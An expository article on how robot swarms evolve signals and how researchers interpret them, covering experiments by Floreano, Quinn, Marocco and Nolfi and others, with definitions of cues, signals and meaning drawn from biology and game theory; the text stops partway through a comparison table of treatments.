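# Emergent signalling in evolved robot swarms, and whether the signals can be interpreted

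## How robots can evolve signals, and what it means to interpret one

A robot swarm is a group of simple robots that act on local information, with no central controller. Researchers who study swarms often evolve the robots' programs. A computer generates programs at random, tests them on a task, and breeds new programs from those that score well. If the robots have lamps, or just bodies that other robots can sense, they often evolve to signal to one another. Biologists use these experiments to study how animal communication could have begun, and engineers use them to look for ways to coordinate machines. Because nobody designed the signals, both groups have to work out what they mean.

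*Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment that shows why evolved signals are hard to interpret. Robots foraged in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. The researchers ran the experiment 20 times with the same robots, arena and scoring, starting each run from new random programs. In 12 runs, the robots evolved to light up mainly near the food and to drive towards blue light. In the other eight, they evolved to light up mainly near the poison, and in seven of those eight they drove away from blue light. A robot moved from the first kind of population to the second would therefore follow blue light to the poison.

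### The evolutionary loop

What evolves in such an experiment is the controller, the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements and signals. Floreano and colleagues used a small neural network with ten inputs and three outputs. Two inputs registered food and poison directly beneath the robot. The other eight came from a camera, which measured red and blue light in each quarter of the robot's surroundings. Two outputs drove the left and right tracks, and the third worked the lamp. Every input fed every output through a connection with its own weight, a number between −1 and 1, so that each output was

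output = tanh(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀)

where the x's are the sensor readings, the w's are the weights, and the function tanh squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1. The lamp went on whenever its output exceeded zero. The network repeated the calculation every 50 milliseconds.

Each of the thirty connections has an eight-bit weight, and together the weights form a string of 240 bits. This string is the genome, which determines the controller and which the computer copies, mixes and mutates between generations. The genome doesn't explicitly refer to signalling. A positive weight between the food input and the lamp pushes a robot to light up on food, and a positive weight between the poison input and the lamp does the same for poison. Whether a robot approaches or flees blue light depends on the weights between the camera and the tracks.

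In each generation of the 20 runs above, a simulator put 100 groups of ten robots through ten one-minute trials. All the robots in a group had the same genome. A robot gained a point for every 50-millisecond cycle on food and lost one for every cycle on poison. The group's average score was its fitness, which the computer used to choose which genomes to copy. The best fifth of the groups supplied the parents of the next generation. The computer paired parents at random and, with a probability of 5 per cent, recombined their genomes at a random point, so that the offspring's genome began like one parent's and ended like the other's. It then flipped each bit with a probability of 1 per cent, which comes to two or three mutations per genome. Ten copies of each new genome formed a group for the next round of trials, and each run lasted 500 generations. Emitting blue light or responding to it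 affected the score only by changing how long the robot or its groupmates spent on food or poison.

### Cues, signals and the starting problem

In a widely used definition from 2003, the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper describe a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of others, that evolved because of this effect, and that works because the receiver's response has also evolved (quoted in Stegmann 2013, *A primer on information and influence in animal communication*). A light that reliably accompanies food therefore need not be a signal. A push also makes another animal move, but *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* notes that selection did not shape it for that effect.

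A cue, by contrast, informs others although it did not evolve to do so. Stegmann gives the example of a rattlesnake's rattle, which probably evolved to ward off predators and is to that extent a signal. But warm snakes rattle faster than cold ones and are more dangerous to ground squirrels, which become more vigilant when they hear the faster rattle. The click rate is therefore a cue to the snake's temperature. Floreano and colleagues found a similar effect in robots that were forced to emit light at random. The robots still evolved to approach blue light, because robots gather at food and many random lamps together are brighter than one. An observer who recorded only where the light was brightest and which robots drove towards it would see much the same pattern as in a population that signals food.

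Signals are also hard to start because, under this definition, they require an evolved sending rule and an evolved response, and each seems to need the other first. Quinn (2001), in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, quotes Maynard Smith: "It's no good making a signal unless it is understood", and nobody will understand it the first time. For example, a mutant that lights its blue lamp on food gains nothing if the other robots ignore blue light, and a mutant that would chase blue light gains nothing if their lamps stay dark.

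In *How do communication systems emerge?*, Scott-Phillips and colleagues (2012) showed mathematically that non-interaction is evolutionarily stable, which means that rare mutants cannot displace it. Communication may therefore fail to appear even when both parties would benefit from it.

Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, found the same in a simulation of light-carrying agents that searched a grid for food. Four numbers, all starting at zero, controlled each agent's behaviour: how readily it used its light, how closely its use of the light depended on food, how readily it moved, and how strongly it steered by other agents' lights. In 500 simulations of 1,000 generations each, communication never emerged, and in the most abundant type of agent none of the four numbers rose above 0.1. Communication emerged in some simulations when the researchers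 supplied one half, either the lighting or the steering, from the start. Quinn therefore considers the paradox only apparent, since in nature either half may already exist for some other reason.

### Two codes with the same score

The philosopher David Lewis devised a game in 1969 that shows how identical experiments can end in opposite codes. A sender observes which of two states holds and gives one of two signals. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses one of two acts. Each act suits exactly one state. Both players score 1 if the act suits the state and 0 if it doesn't.

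Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, sets out all the possible rules and their average payoffs, on the assumption that the two states are equally likely. In the robots' terms, with a sender at either food or poison and a lamp that is either lit or dark, the payoffs are these:

| | Approach lit, avoid dark | Avoid lit, approach dark | Always approach | Always avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
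| **Lit at food, dark at poison** | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| **Dark at food, lit at poison** | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| **Always lit** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| **Always dark** | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two cells with a 1 are the only ones in which a player who is the only one to change rules is sure to do worse. Game theorists call such a combination of rules a strict Nash equilibrium. Both combinations are also conventions as Huttegger, following Lewis and others, uses the term, because everyone has an interest in keeping to them and an alternative would have served as well.

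In *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008) describes the underlying symmetry. If the two signals are exchanged in both the sender's rule and the receiver's, every payoff stays the same. A lit lamp is no better suited to signalling food than poison. In Skyrms's simplest evolutionary models, the starting mix of rules in the population determines which convention takes hold. The symmetry is only approximate in a physical arena, but it is close enough for both codes to evolve and persist. An observer therefore has to study a given population's own rules to learn what blue light means there, because examining the lamp, the task or the score can't reveal it.

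The game makes the starting problem look easier than it is. Skyrms reports in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that when the states are equally likely, evolution carries almost every starting population to one of the two conventions. But in the game, the sender always gives some signal and the receiver always sees it, and Blythe and Scott-Phillips object that models of this type show how communication changes rather than how it begins. Even within the game, the result depends on how likely each state is. If one state holds nine times in ten, receivers who ignore the signals and always choose the act that suits that state score 0.9. A mutant receiver who responds to signals that senders still give at random scores only 0.5, so the population can remain without communication.

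### What "meaning" can refer to

The claim that blue light "means food" in one of these populations can be understood in three ways, and each requires different evidence.

One way to interpret a signal is to say what it correlates with. Suppose robots visit food and poison equally often, and light up on 80 per cent of their visits to food and 10 per cent of their visits to poison. A lit lamp then raises the probability of food from 50 per cent to about 89 per cent. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) define a signal's informational content as the probability of each state, here food or poison, given the signal. Skyrms's version divides each state's new probability by its old one and takes the base-2 logarithm, which gives about +0.83 for food and −2.17 for poison. Recordings of robots doing their task are enough to estimate these figures.

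Another is a claim about what the signal makes receivers do. To test it, an observer has to intervene, for instance by switching on a lamp where there is neither food nor poison and watching which robots come. Correlation between signal and state isn't enough, because senders in the table that light up at food can meet receivers that avoid lit lamps. The signal then matches the state perfectly, but every act is wrong. *Towards a mathematical theory of meaningful communication* (Corominas-Murtra, Fortuny and Solé, 2014) gives the example of a listener who always takes "fire" for "water" and "water" for "fire". This exchange is flawless by the standard measure, mutual information, which is the number of bits an observer learns about one variable from another.

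The last is a historical claim about which effect led selection to favour the signal. Shea and colleagues define a related notion, functional content, as the state of the world that helps to sustain both the sending of a signal and the response to it. Their example is the alarm call that vervet monkeys give for snakes. Many of these calls may be false alarms. Their content is still "snake", however weakly they correlate with snakes, if responding has helped the listeners only when a snake was there. Biologists can seldom reconstruct such a history, but experimenters with robots can keep every genome and score, and can repeat the evolution with the lamps disabled.

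### Information or influence

Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether the word "information" belongs in such accounts at all. Even in work on Lewis's game, the emphasis has shifted from coordination to information. In *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023) counted 138 uses of "coordination" and 11 of "information" in Lewis's 1969 book, compared with 7 and 358 in Skyrms's 2010 book.

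Skyrms measures the information a signal carries by how far it changes the probabilities of the states the sender may have seen and of the acts the receiver may choose. This account is easy to apply to robots because it doesn't require either party to have a mental life. Its defenders also cite experiments, described by Stegmann, in which researchers played recorded vervet alarm calls to wild vervets when no predator was near, and the listeners took the precautions suited to the predator that the call normally signals. But if a signal's content is just the set of probabilities that go with it, it is hard to see how a signal could ever be false. Birch (2014), in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, raises this objection and proposes that the content is instead the information the signal would carry at the nearest equilibrium where different states get different signals.

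Richard Dawkins and John Krebs took another view in 1978. In their definition, listed by Billings and Blumstein (2018), a sender acts on the receiver's senses so that the receiver's behaviour changes to the sender's advantage. They reasoned that senders do not always gain by revealing what they know or intend. Where most signals are honest, cheats can prosper, and receivers should then learn to ignore the signals. They concluded that signals evolve to manipulate. In 1984 Krebs and Dawkins gave receivers a more active part, as "mind-readers" who predict what others will do from regularities in their behaviour, and conceded that information matters.

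Owren, Rendall and Ryan (2010), in *Redefining animal signaling*, go further and drop "encoded information" from the definition. They object that nobody has said what encoded information is, so no test could show that it is absent. They also think the term assumes cooperation, because sender and receiver would first have had to agree on a code. Their main example is the túngara frog. Males add a "chuck" to their mating call, which attracts females, even those of related species whose males never make the sound, so the males seem to have exploited a sensitivity that females already had. Owren and colleagues define signalling as the use of specialised behaviour or body structures to influence another individual, whether or not the other benefits or has evolved a response. Under this definition, even a blow can be a signal if it evolved to influence others.

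According to Stegmann's summary, defenders of information reply that by "information" they mean only a correlation that lets a receiver predict something. They add that if responding regularly harmed receivers, they would evolve to stop, and signalling would collapse. Owren and colleagues answer that resisting signals has drawbacks and limits, since an animal needs the same eyes and ears to find food and avoid predators.

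The two sides disagree less than it seems, because Owren and colleagues accept statistical correlation as legitimate and object only to the idea that a signal contains content. Still, they would judge an interpretation differently. On Skyrms's view, "blue light means food" is correct if the light raises the probability of food, and the information gets through if receivers act as they would have if they had seen the food themselves. On the influence view, the interpreter should identify how the light changes the receivers' movements, trace that change from the camera through the weights to the tracks, and show that selection favoured lighting up because of it. The two standards lead to different conclusions about the robots that Floreano and colleagues forced to emit light at random. Their light raised the probability of food, so it carried information by Skyrms's measure. Owren and colleagues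 would not say the robots had signalled, just as they don't say an infant monkey signals when it crawls into a bush and makes it shake, even though its mother can use the shaking to find it.

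## From built-in channels to signalling through movement (1991 to 2008)

The blue lamp in the experiment by Floreano and colleagues is a dedicated channel, a device that the designers supply only for signalling. An observer who doesn't yet know the robots' code still knows to watch the lamp. The first simulations of evolving communication, in the early 1990s, also had dedicated channels. From 2001, researchers also evolved robots that had no such device and signalled by the way they moved, so an observer has to find the signal before interpreting it.

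### Agents with a built-in channel

Marocco and Nolfi, in *Emergence of Communication in Embodied Agents*, describe a simulation that Gregory Werner and Michael Dyer published in 1991. Male and female agents lived on a grid and had to meet to mate. The females could not move and the males could not see. A female detected the position and heading of the nearest male within the five-by-five block of cells around her, and sent three binary digits to every male in the block. Werner and Dyer rewarded mating but not signalling itself, yet the females evolved a few distinct signals. The researchers watched how the males moved after each signal and could translate the signals as "go forward", "turn left" and "turn right". Three binary digits allow only eight signals, few enough to examine them all.

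Quinn objects to this design as a model of how communication begins, and also to simulations by Bruce MacLennan and by David Ackley and Michael Littman. In all of them, the designer marks out certain acts as potential signals. These acts affect only a special sensor, which responds to nothing else. Quinn accepts this for agents that already communicate. But a population that does not yet communicate has no reason to have such acts and sensors, and the design rules out their having had another use first, so it doesn't explain how communication begins.

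Quinn describes two ways such an earlier use can arise in nature. Animals gain by reacting to movements that precede an attack, and those movements can then evolve to exploit the reaction. A signal can also exploit a response that serves another purpose. For example, male *Neumania papillator* water mites court by moving their legs rapidly to make the water vibrate, and females already respond to vibrations to locate prey. A simulation can reproduce either route only if the acts that might become signals also do something else.

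### Two robots that have to agree who leads

Quinn therefore simulated a pair of Kheperas, small cylindrical robots that each had two wheels and eight infrared proximity sensors with a range of just under 5 centimetres. The robots started within range of each other and had ten seconds to move 25 centimetres from their starting point without colliding or losing contact. They could easily cover that distance at their top speed of 8 centimetres a second, but a robot that simply drove off would soon be out of its partner's range. Because the robots were round, their sensors also could not detect which way a partner was facing, so a pair could not just match headings as simulated flocks do.

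The population held 180 genomes. Each robot went through 90 trials, two from each of 45 starting arrangements. It had a different partner in every trial, and both partners received the same score. Quinn ran the evolution 30 times, for 2,000 generations each. In 27 runs the robots succeeded, with scores consistently above 0.975 out of 1. In all 27, one robot led and the other followed, and any robot could take either role.

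Quinn analysed one run in detail. Each robot turns anticlockwise until it almost faces its partner, and usually one finishes first. That robot drives up to its partner, which is still turning, and stays within about 2 centimetres of it, rocking back and forth. When the second robot has finished turning, it backs away, and the first follows. The pair travels like this for the rest of the trial, with the leader in reverse. The close approach thus works as a signal, to which the partner responds by reversing. A robot that finishes turning before its partner has come close approaches instead and becomes the follower. From a minority of starting positions, the two finish at nearly the same time, and a more complicated interaction then determines which one leads.

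So far this is a reading of the robots' movements, and another observer might read them differently. To check it, Quinn stripped the evolved neural network of every neuron and connection that had no function. Four neurons and two of the eight sensors remained: sensor 0, just in front of the left wheel, and sensor 3, on the right of the front pair. Without any input, one neuron fires constantly and turns the robot anticlockwise, so the partner normally comes into range of sensor 0 first. What happens next depends on the distance:

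- If the partner is very close, it saturates sensor 0. After three time steps of saturation, a second neuron fires and activates a third, and the robot reverses. This is the response to the signal.
- If the partner is further away, the robot keeps turning until sensor 3 detects it. Even a weak reading there makes the robot drive forwards. Driving forwards weakens the reading, the robot turns again, and by repeating this it approaches its partner in an arc. This is the signal.

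Sensor 0 also explains the rocking, because it makes a robot that has come too close back off briefly.

The wiring confirms that closeness causes the reversal. Nothing in the network favours one translation, such as "you lead", over another, such as "I have finished turning". Quinn's analysis does trace the influence from the sensors to the wheels, as Owren and colleagues would want, but it does not show whether selection favoured the approach because of its effect.

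### How collision avoidance became a signal

Quinn answered that question by looking at earlier generations of the run. By about generation 20, the robots switched on both motors and drove straight ahead, which earned some points before they lost contact. Between generations 50 and 100, they evolved to avoid collisions by turning, stopping, or stopping one wheel and reversing the other. As a result, two robots that met head-on got stuck moving towards each other, backing off and moving forward again.

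At generation 110, some robots had begun to reverse after their partner had been close for some time. This cleared the way for the partner, which drove forwards again and so followed. It worked only between a robot that reversed and one that did not, so two robots of the same type stayed stuck. Both types persisted until about generation 370, and each became better at its role. Robots also began to circle, and later to rotate, when they sensed nothing, which made close encounters more likely. The finished behaviour took about another thousand generations to form.

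The response therefore came before the signal. At generation 110, prolonged closeness was only a cue, a by-product of two robots trying not to collide. It became a signal as later robots evolved behaviour that produced it and so triggered the reversal. This is the first of Quinn's two natural routes, in which receivers react to something informative and senders then evolve to exploit the reaction. Quinn offers the model as a proof of concept and reconstructs the history of only one run, so the work shows that this route is possible but not how often evolution takes it.

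### Three physical robots

Quinn, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Evolving controllers for a homogeneous system of physical robots*, extended the task to three real robots, each about 17 centimetres wide, with two infrared sensors at the front and two at the back. The robots had to move one metre as a group from random starting positions. A central computer ran the three controllers and exchanged sensor readings and motor commands with the robots by radio, but it passed nothing from one controller to another. The controllers evolved in simulation, where the score for a trial was

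score = P × Σ f(dₜ, Dₜ₋₁) × (1 − tanh(sₜ/20))

Here dₜ is the group's distance from its starting point at time step t, and Dₜ₋₁ is its previous best distance. The function f gives any gain over that previous best, up to one metre. The number sₜ measures how far the group has spread beyond sensor range, so gains count for less when a robot strays. P starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 as collisions increase to the permitted maximum of 20. No term refers to leading, following or signalling.

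The best team succeeded in all of 100 consecutive trials with the physical robots. The robots travelled in a line, swinging from side to side, with the front robot in reverse and the other two driving forwards. They stayed together almost entirely by detecting one another's infrared beams directly. Engineers normally regard this as interference, because a robot measures the reflection of its own infrared light and cannot tell that reflection from another robot's beam. But direct beams can be detected from about 30 centimetres away, compared with 18 for reflections, and the evolved robots used the extra range. Bernard and colleagues later found evidence of other unplanned channels.

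To find out what each robot contributed, Quinn and colleagues removed robots from the line or rearranged them. Without the rear robot, the other two kept their formation but stopped travelling, and when the researchers put it back, the group moved off again. Without the front robot, the middle one swung round and formed a stationary pair with the rear one. When the researchers turned the middle robot round, the whole line set off in the opposite direction, and the front and rear robots exchanged roles. A robot's role therefore depended on its place in the line rather than on any lasting difference in its controller.

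These tests show that one robot influences another, but signalling as Maynard Smith and Harper define it requires more than influence. The middle robot drives forwards because it senses the rear robot behind it. Removing the rear robot reveals this dependence, but it cannot show whether the rear robot's position evolved because of its effect on the middle robot or merely has that effect.

### Whether the roles were innate

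Shibuya, Iizuka and Yamamoto (2018), in *Evolution of communication through differentiation of communicative and goal-directed behaviors*, point to Quinn's remark that the population had contained two types that did better together than apart. They suggest that the original pair's roles may have been built into different controllers, and that the robots may have completed the task without communicating.

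This describes the run fairly well between generations 110 and 370, when some robots could reverse out of a deadlock and others could not, but it does not fit the end of the run. Quinn reports that all the successful runs ended in uniform populations in which neither robot was biased towards either role, and the analysed network contains both the approach and the reversal. Shibuya and colleagues have a point about the design, because Quinn paired different members of a population, and only evolution had made them alike. The objection applies less to the physical robots of 2003, since all three ran copies of one controller.

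Shibuya and colleagues simulated three robots with identical controllers and started them in a symmetrical triangle, so that only random noise and the robots' interaction could produce different roles. After 2,000 generations the best team scored 0.96 out of 1. The robots first turned to face one another and rocked back and forth. Then two lined up side by side, the one that faced outwards drove off, and the others followed it in the centre and rear positions.

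To find when the roles became fixed, the researchers saved the state of a trial at every time step and restarted the trial 100 times from each saved state with different random noise. Before step 75, or 7.5 seconds into the 30-second trial, different noise could lead to different roles. After that, every restart produced the original roles. The researchers then replaced one robot with a recording of its movements from another successful trial. The recorded robot moved plausibly but could not react to the others, and the score fell from 0.95 to 0.56. When the recording replaced a robot only after step 100, the score stayed at 0.95 for the front or centre robot but fell to 0.42 for the rear one. So the robots needed to react to one another early in the trial, but later only the rear robot did.

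Part of the early drop has a simpler cause, because a robot that cannot react also cannot get out of the way, and collisions increased. Shibuya and colleagues therefore also measured transfer entropy, which is how many bits one robot's current movement adds to a prediction of another's next movement:

TE(J→I) = Σ p(iₜ₊₁, iₜ, jₜ) log₂ [ p(iₜ₊₁ | iₜ, jₜ) / p(iₜ₊₁ | iₜ) ]

Here iₜ and jₜ are the movements of robots I and J at step t, each one of nine possible combinations of wheel commands. Transfer entropy was higher while the robots were settling their roles. Afterwards it was lower and came mainly from the front robot. But the team calculated it over windows of 50 steps, and three movements with nine values each can combine in 729 ways. A sample this small inflates the measure, especially when movements vary a lot, as they did in the early phase, so the recordings are stronger evidence.

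In a final test, the researchers slowed one robot from 8 to 6 centimetres a second. They reasoned that a message should still be understood after such a change, as speech is at a different volume. The robots still took about 75 steps to settle their roles, but the slow robot had difficulty taking the front role, so its speed affected the outcome.

### Four robots and two areas

Marocco and Nolfi returned to a dedicated channel but did not specify how the robots should use it. Four simulated robots moved around a square arena, 270 centimetres wide, with two circular target areas. At each time step, a team gained 0.25 points for every robot in an area and lost 1 point for every robot beyond the second in the same area, so the best result was two robots in each. A robot could sense nearby obstacles and whether it was on a target area, but could not count the others there. It continuously emitted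 a signal between 0 and 1, and robots up to a metre away could detect the signal's value and rough direction. All four robots in a team had the same controller. In one version, the controller responded only to current inputs. In the other, two extra neurons with feedback connections gave it a short memory.

Marocco and Nolfi ran each version ten times for 100 generations and analysed the best team from each. The two teams used signals in much the same situations:

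| Sender's situation | Value with memory | Value without memory | Effect on robots that detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching, with no other robot in range | 0.42 | 0.07 | With memory, prompts the signal in the next row; without memory, improves the search |
| Searching near another searcher | varies around 0.33 | no separate signal | Searchers find an area sooner |
| Alone in a target area | 0.85 | 0.45 | Searchers approach and go almost silent |
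| Searching, and detecting a robot alone in an area | 0.07 | 0.01 | Leaves the other robot's signal undisturbed |
| Sharing an area with another robot | varies around 0.57 | varies around 0.25 | Searchers stay away; a third robot in the area tends to leave |

The values are conventions specific to each team. A value of 0.07 accompanies an ordinary search in one team and an approach to an occupied area in the other. A value just over 0.4 comes from a lone searcher in the first team and from a robot that has found a target in the second.

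The researchers tested what the signals did by staging simple situations and comparing normal robots with robots that could not detect signals. When one robot was already in a target area, a second robot with memory joined it within 100 seconds in 97.2 per cent of trials, compared with 75.4 per cent without signal detection. When two robots were in the area, a third wrongly entered in 2.3 per cent of trials, compared with 82.6 per cent without it. When three robots started in the same area, one left in 84.6 per cent of trials, compared with 2.7 per cent without it.

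The near-silence of an approaching robot is essential. When the researchers stopped searchers from going quiet, both robots reached the area in only 23.8 per cent of trials, far fewer than when the robots could detect no signals at all. Marocco and Nolfi's shorter account of the experiment, *Self-Organization of Communication in Evolving Robots*, gives 0.12 per cent. A robot alone in an area changes its own signal when it detects another robot's signal, so a searcher that keeps signalling disturbs the signal that should attract it. An observer who tested the code only by cutting off all signals would have underestimated how much this silence matters.

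When two robots are in the same area, their signals also give other robots information that neither sender has, because neither can sense that the area holds two. Each robot's signal suppresses the other's by an amount that depends on direction, and both robots keep turning on the spot, so their signals rise and fall together. Replacing this fluctuating signal with a constant value lowered the score for all ten values the researchers tried. With values below 0.7, robots left areas that held only two. With higher values, the signal no longer kept others out or made a third robot leave. The rhythm also changed when a third robot arrived, which a dictionary listing only each signal's average value would not record.

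Marocco and Nolfi note that the attracting signal fits both sides of the dispute over whether signals convey information or influence receivers. The robot in the target area can be said either to inform the searcher of the area's location or to manipulate the searcher's movements.

### Why the signals make no sense without the movements

The two teams also searched differently. Robots without memory drove in tight curves, while robots with memory drove in wider ones and found the areas faster. When neither team could detect signals, all four robots were in target areas about 17 per cent of the time without memory and 44 per cent with it. The teams still scored similarly, because the better searchers crowded into the same area more often. Wide curves help only if signals reliably prevent crowding, as they did for the robots with memory. An observer who studied only those robots' movements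 would miss this and see a search strategy seriously flawed by crowding.

In *Origins of Communication in Evolving Robots*, Marocco and Nolfi (2006) show how signalling and movement developed together. They ran the version with memory for 2,000 generations and traced the ancestors of the best final robot, one per generation. The robots in generation 1 already emitted different values in different situations, because even a random network's output varies with its inputs. Only the signals between searching robots were useful, because they helped the robots reach a target area sooner. By generation 7, the robots had evolved to stay in a target area by turning on the spot. The signals they emitted there were harmful at this stage, because they made other robots less likely to join them.

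By generation 14, searchers went almost silent when they detected a robot in an area. That robot's signal then stayed steady, which attracted them. Robots were already attracted to steady signals, but until then a robot in an area had produced one only when no other robot was near enough to detect it. As in Quinn's run, the response existed before the signalling that relied on it. Two robots still could not share an area, because their signals tended to drive one of them out. By generation 20, they had evolved a signal that let both stay and kept others away. Each step depended on an earlier one, since a signal that attracts robots to a target is useless until a robot can stay there to send it.

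For the next 1,700 generations or so, the jobs of the five signals hardly changed, but their values drifted. This did little harm, because the robots' responses changed with them. An accurate list of what each value meant could therefore become wrong a few hundred generations later, in the same lineage, without any change in the task. Movements drifted too. At generation 225 the robots went round in circles instead of exploring unless others' signals helped them, but by generation 230 they could explore on their own again. The team's success rate rose from 62 to 79 per cent after generation 1,700, as the signal values spread further apart. Marocco and Nolfi have only preliminary evidence that the earlier drift made this improvement possible.

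### Sound signals that nobody rewarded

Several groups of researchers gave robots loudspeakers and microphones. In *Evolution of Signaling in a Multi-Robot System*, Ampatzis, Tuci and colleagues (2008) evolved pairs of robots to tell two environments apart, and some of the pairs began to signal although the score gave no credit for it. Supporting material by Ampatzis, Tuci and colleagues (2006) describes the behaviour. In both environments, a band on the floor surrounds a light. In one, the band has a gap that the robots should go through to reach the light. In the other, there is no gap, and the robots should turn round and leave. A robot can tell that there is no gap only by circling along the band for long enough without finding one.

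In a signalling pair, the neuron that controls a robot's loudspeaker gradually becomes more active as the robot circles, and passes a threshold when the robot decides that there is no gap. The other robot leaves when it hears the sound, even if it has not yet decided for itself. According to Ampatzis and colleagues, this signalling makes the group's decisions faster and more robust, and the benefit carried over to physical robots. An earlier paper by Ampatzis, Tuci and colleagues, *Evolving communicating agents that integrate information over time*, reports a similar benefit with two robots.

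To test which parts of the network mattered, Ampatzis and colleagues disabled the neurons one at a time, fixing each neuron's activity at its lifetime average and running 500 trials in each environment. In the signalling pair, disabling either the neuron that received sound or the one that produced it prevented the robots from solving the environment without a gap, as expected. But a pair that did not rely on sound to make its decision also failed in that environment when the sound-receiving neuron was disabled. These robots stayed on the band, though they still found the gap when there was one. The test alone would have suggested that they communicated. A neuron fixed at its average still feeds a constant value into the rest of the network, which may be enough to upset it. A drop in performance after such damage is therefore weak evidence of communication unless the same damage leaves a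 pair known not to signal unaffected.

In a trial with four physical robots, twice as many as had evolved together, the sound made robots leave and also stopped them avoiding obstacles, so those that left ran into one another. This situation had probably never arisen with only two robots.

Other tasks made sound more necessary. Tuci and Ampatzis (2007) evolved two robots that had to combine their separate experiences by switching a single tone on and off. Trianni, Labella and Dorigo added sound signalling to physically linked robots. *Self-Organisation and Communication in Groups of Simulated and Physical Robots* compares three versions of a task in which robots had to move together without driving into holes: one without direct signalling, one with hand-designed signals, and one with evolved signals. The version with evolved signals worked best.

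*Evolving homogeneous neuro-controllers for a group of heterogeneous robots* (Tuci, Ampatzis and colleagues, 2008) describes a stranger code. Three simulated robots had to reach a light at the end of a corridor. Two could sense obstacles but not the light, and the third could sense the light but not obstacles, so they had to stay together. The best group reached the light without a collision in over 90 per cent of trials. All three robots emitted a loud tone with no rhythm, and more than 90 per cent of what each robot heard was its own sound. The third robot was not announcing the direction of the light, as one might expect, nor were the others warning it of walls.

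The useful variation in the sound came from the listener, because the robots rotated as they travelled and each robot's body blocked the others' sound from its microphones at some moments but not at others. The resulting changes in loudness were small and noisy, but they depended on where the other robots were. To test whether the robots used these changes, Tuci and colleagues altered the simulation so that robots of one type heard those of the other type as if they were in a different direction. The larger the error, the more often the group failed, whichever type received the false directions. Reducing the difference in loudness between a robot's two microphones also caused failures. The group therefore needed the sound, even though a recording of the loudspeakers would have given an observer almost nothing to decode.

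## Robots that signal food or poison (2007)

The blue lamp in the experiment by Floreano and colleagues is much simpler than this sound code. It is either on or off, and the network has no hidden neurons between the sensors and the lamp. The experiment also varied how the robots were scored. In the studies by Quinn and by Marocco and Nolfi, all the robots in a team received the same score, but here a robot could lose points by helping others find the food.

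### Why a free signal can be costly

The arena was a square 3 metres wide. The food and the poison stood near opposite corners, and both emitted red light that robots could see from anywhere. The food sat on a circle of grey paper with a radius of 25 centimetres, and the poison sat on a black circle of the same size. Robots detected the paper with infrared sensors on their undersides, so they had to drive onto it to tell whether they had reached food or poison.

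Robots lost no points for switching on the blue lamp. But only eight of the ten robots in a group could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed one another away. A robot that attracted others to the food therefore risked losing its place and the points that came with it, so Floreano and colleagues treat signalling food as a costly act.

### Four treatments

How this disadvantage affects evolution depends on whose genomes the computer copies. One of the two conditions the researchers varied was relatedness, the genetic similarity of robots in a group, from 0 for a random mixture to 1 for clones. A group of clones had ten copies of one genome. For unrelated groups, the computer made 1,000 separate genomes and distributed them at random among the 100 groups.

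The other condition was the level of selection. Under individual selection, the 200 highest-scoring robots out of 1,000 became parents. Under group selection, all 200 robots from the 20 best groups became parents, including any that scored poorly themselves.

These choices gave four treatments. Each had 20 runs with working lamps and 20 control runs with the lamps disabled, for a total of 160 runs. The 12 runs in which robots signalled food and the eight in which they signalled poison used clones and group selection.

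When a robot loses its place at the food to a clone, the points go to an identical genome. Under group selection, the points still count towards the average that determines whether the robot's genome is copied. But when unrelated robots compete individually, the points go to a rival. Signalling food should therefore evolve most easily in the first three treatments.

In all the control runs, robots evolved to find food, and more than half of them reached it within 30 seconds. Scores were still highest for clones under group selection and lowest for unrelated robots under group selection. Floreano and colleagues attribute the differences between treatments to how efficiently selection worked in each. Isolating the effect of the lamps therefore requires comparing each treatment with its own controls.

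### Measuring both halves of the code

Floreano and colleagues reduced each run to two numbers. The first describes when robots switch on their lamps:

s = (share of time at food with the lamp on) − (share of time at poison with the lamp on)

A value of 1 means that robots always light up at the food and never at the poison, and −1 means the reverse.

The second number describes the response. The researchers placed a robot 50 centimetres from a stationary robot with its lamp on, and checked half a second later whether it had moved closer or further away. They tested each of the ten robots in a group four times and calculated

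b = (approaches − retreats) / 40

They then averaged both numbers over the 100 groups in the population. They measured s by watching the robots forage, and b by an intervention in which they chose where the lit lamp would be.

Both numbers can hide differences between robots. An s of 0 could mean that no robot ever lights up at either object, that every robot lights up equally at both, or that half the groups signal food and half signal poison.

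### Food runs and poison runs

Signalling and response matched in all but one of the 20 runs with clones and group selection. In the exception, the robots lit up mainly at the poison but generally did not avoid blue light, so an observer who inferred the receivers' response from the senders' behaviour would have been wrong.

Across the 20 runs, the rank correlation between s and b was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the runs had the same order on both measures. The more a population's robots lit their lamps near food rather than poison, the more strongly they tended to approach blue light.

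Runs in which the robots signalled food scored 259.6 on average, about 32 per cent more than the 197.0 for runs in which they signalled poison. Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, gives the same results as 0.43 and 0.33, on a scale where 1 would mean that every robot spent the whole trial on food. The ratio between the two codes is nearly the same in both versions. Adding up points over ten trials of 1,200 cycles, as the 2007 paper describes, should give scores in the thousands, so the higher figures must use some other scale.

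Floreano and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A robot at the food can keep its lamp on for as long as it feeds, whereas a robot that stays on the poison to warn others loses points. Robots crowding around the food also block its red light, but their own blue lights remain easy to see. For these reasons, the symmetry of Lewis's game is only approximate in the arena. Even so, eight of the 20 runs ended with the less effective code.

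The other treatments produced similar codes, except when unrelated robots competed individually:

| Treatment | Group score compared with disabled lamps | Correlation between s and b | Time with lamp on at poison, in runs that signalled poison | Runs that changed code in the last 200 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clones, group selection** | higher | 0.74 | 82.3% | 0 |
| **Clones, individual selection** | higher | 0.81 | 18.3% | 3 |
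| **Unrelated, group selection** | higher | 0.60 | 24.0% | 1 |
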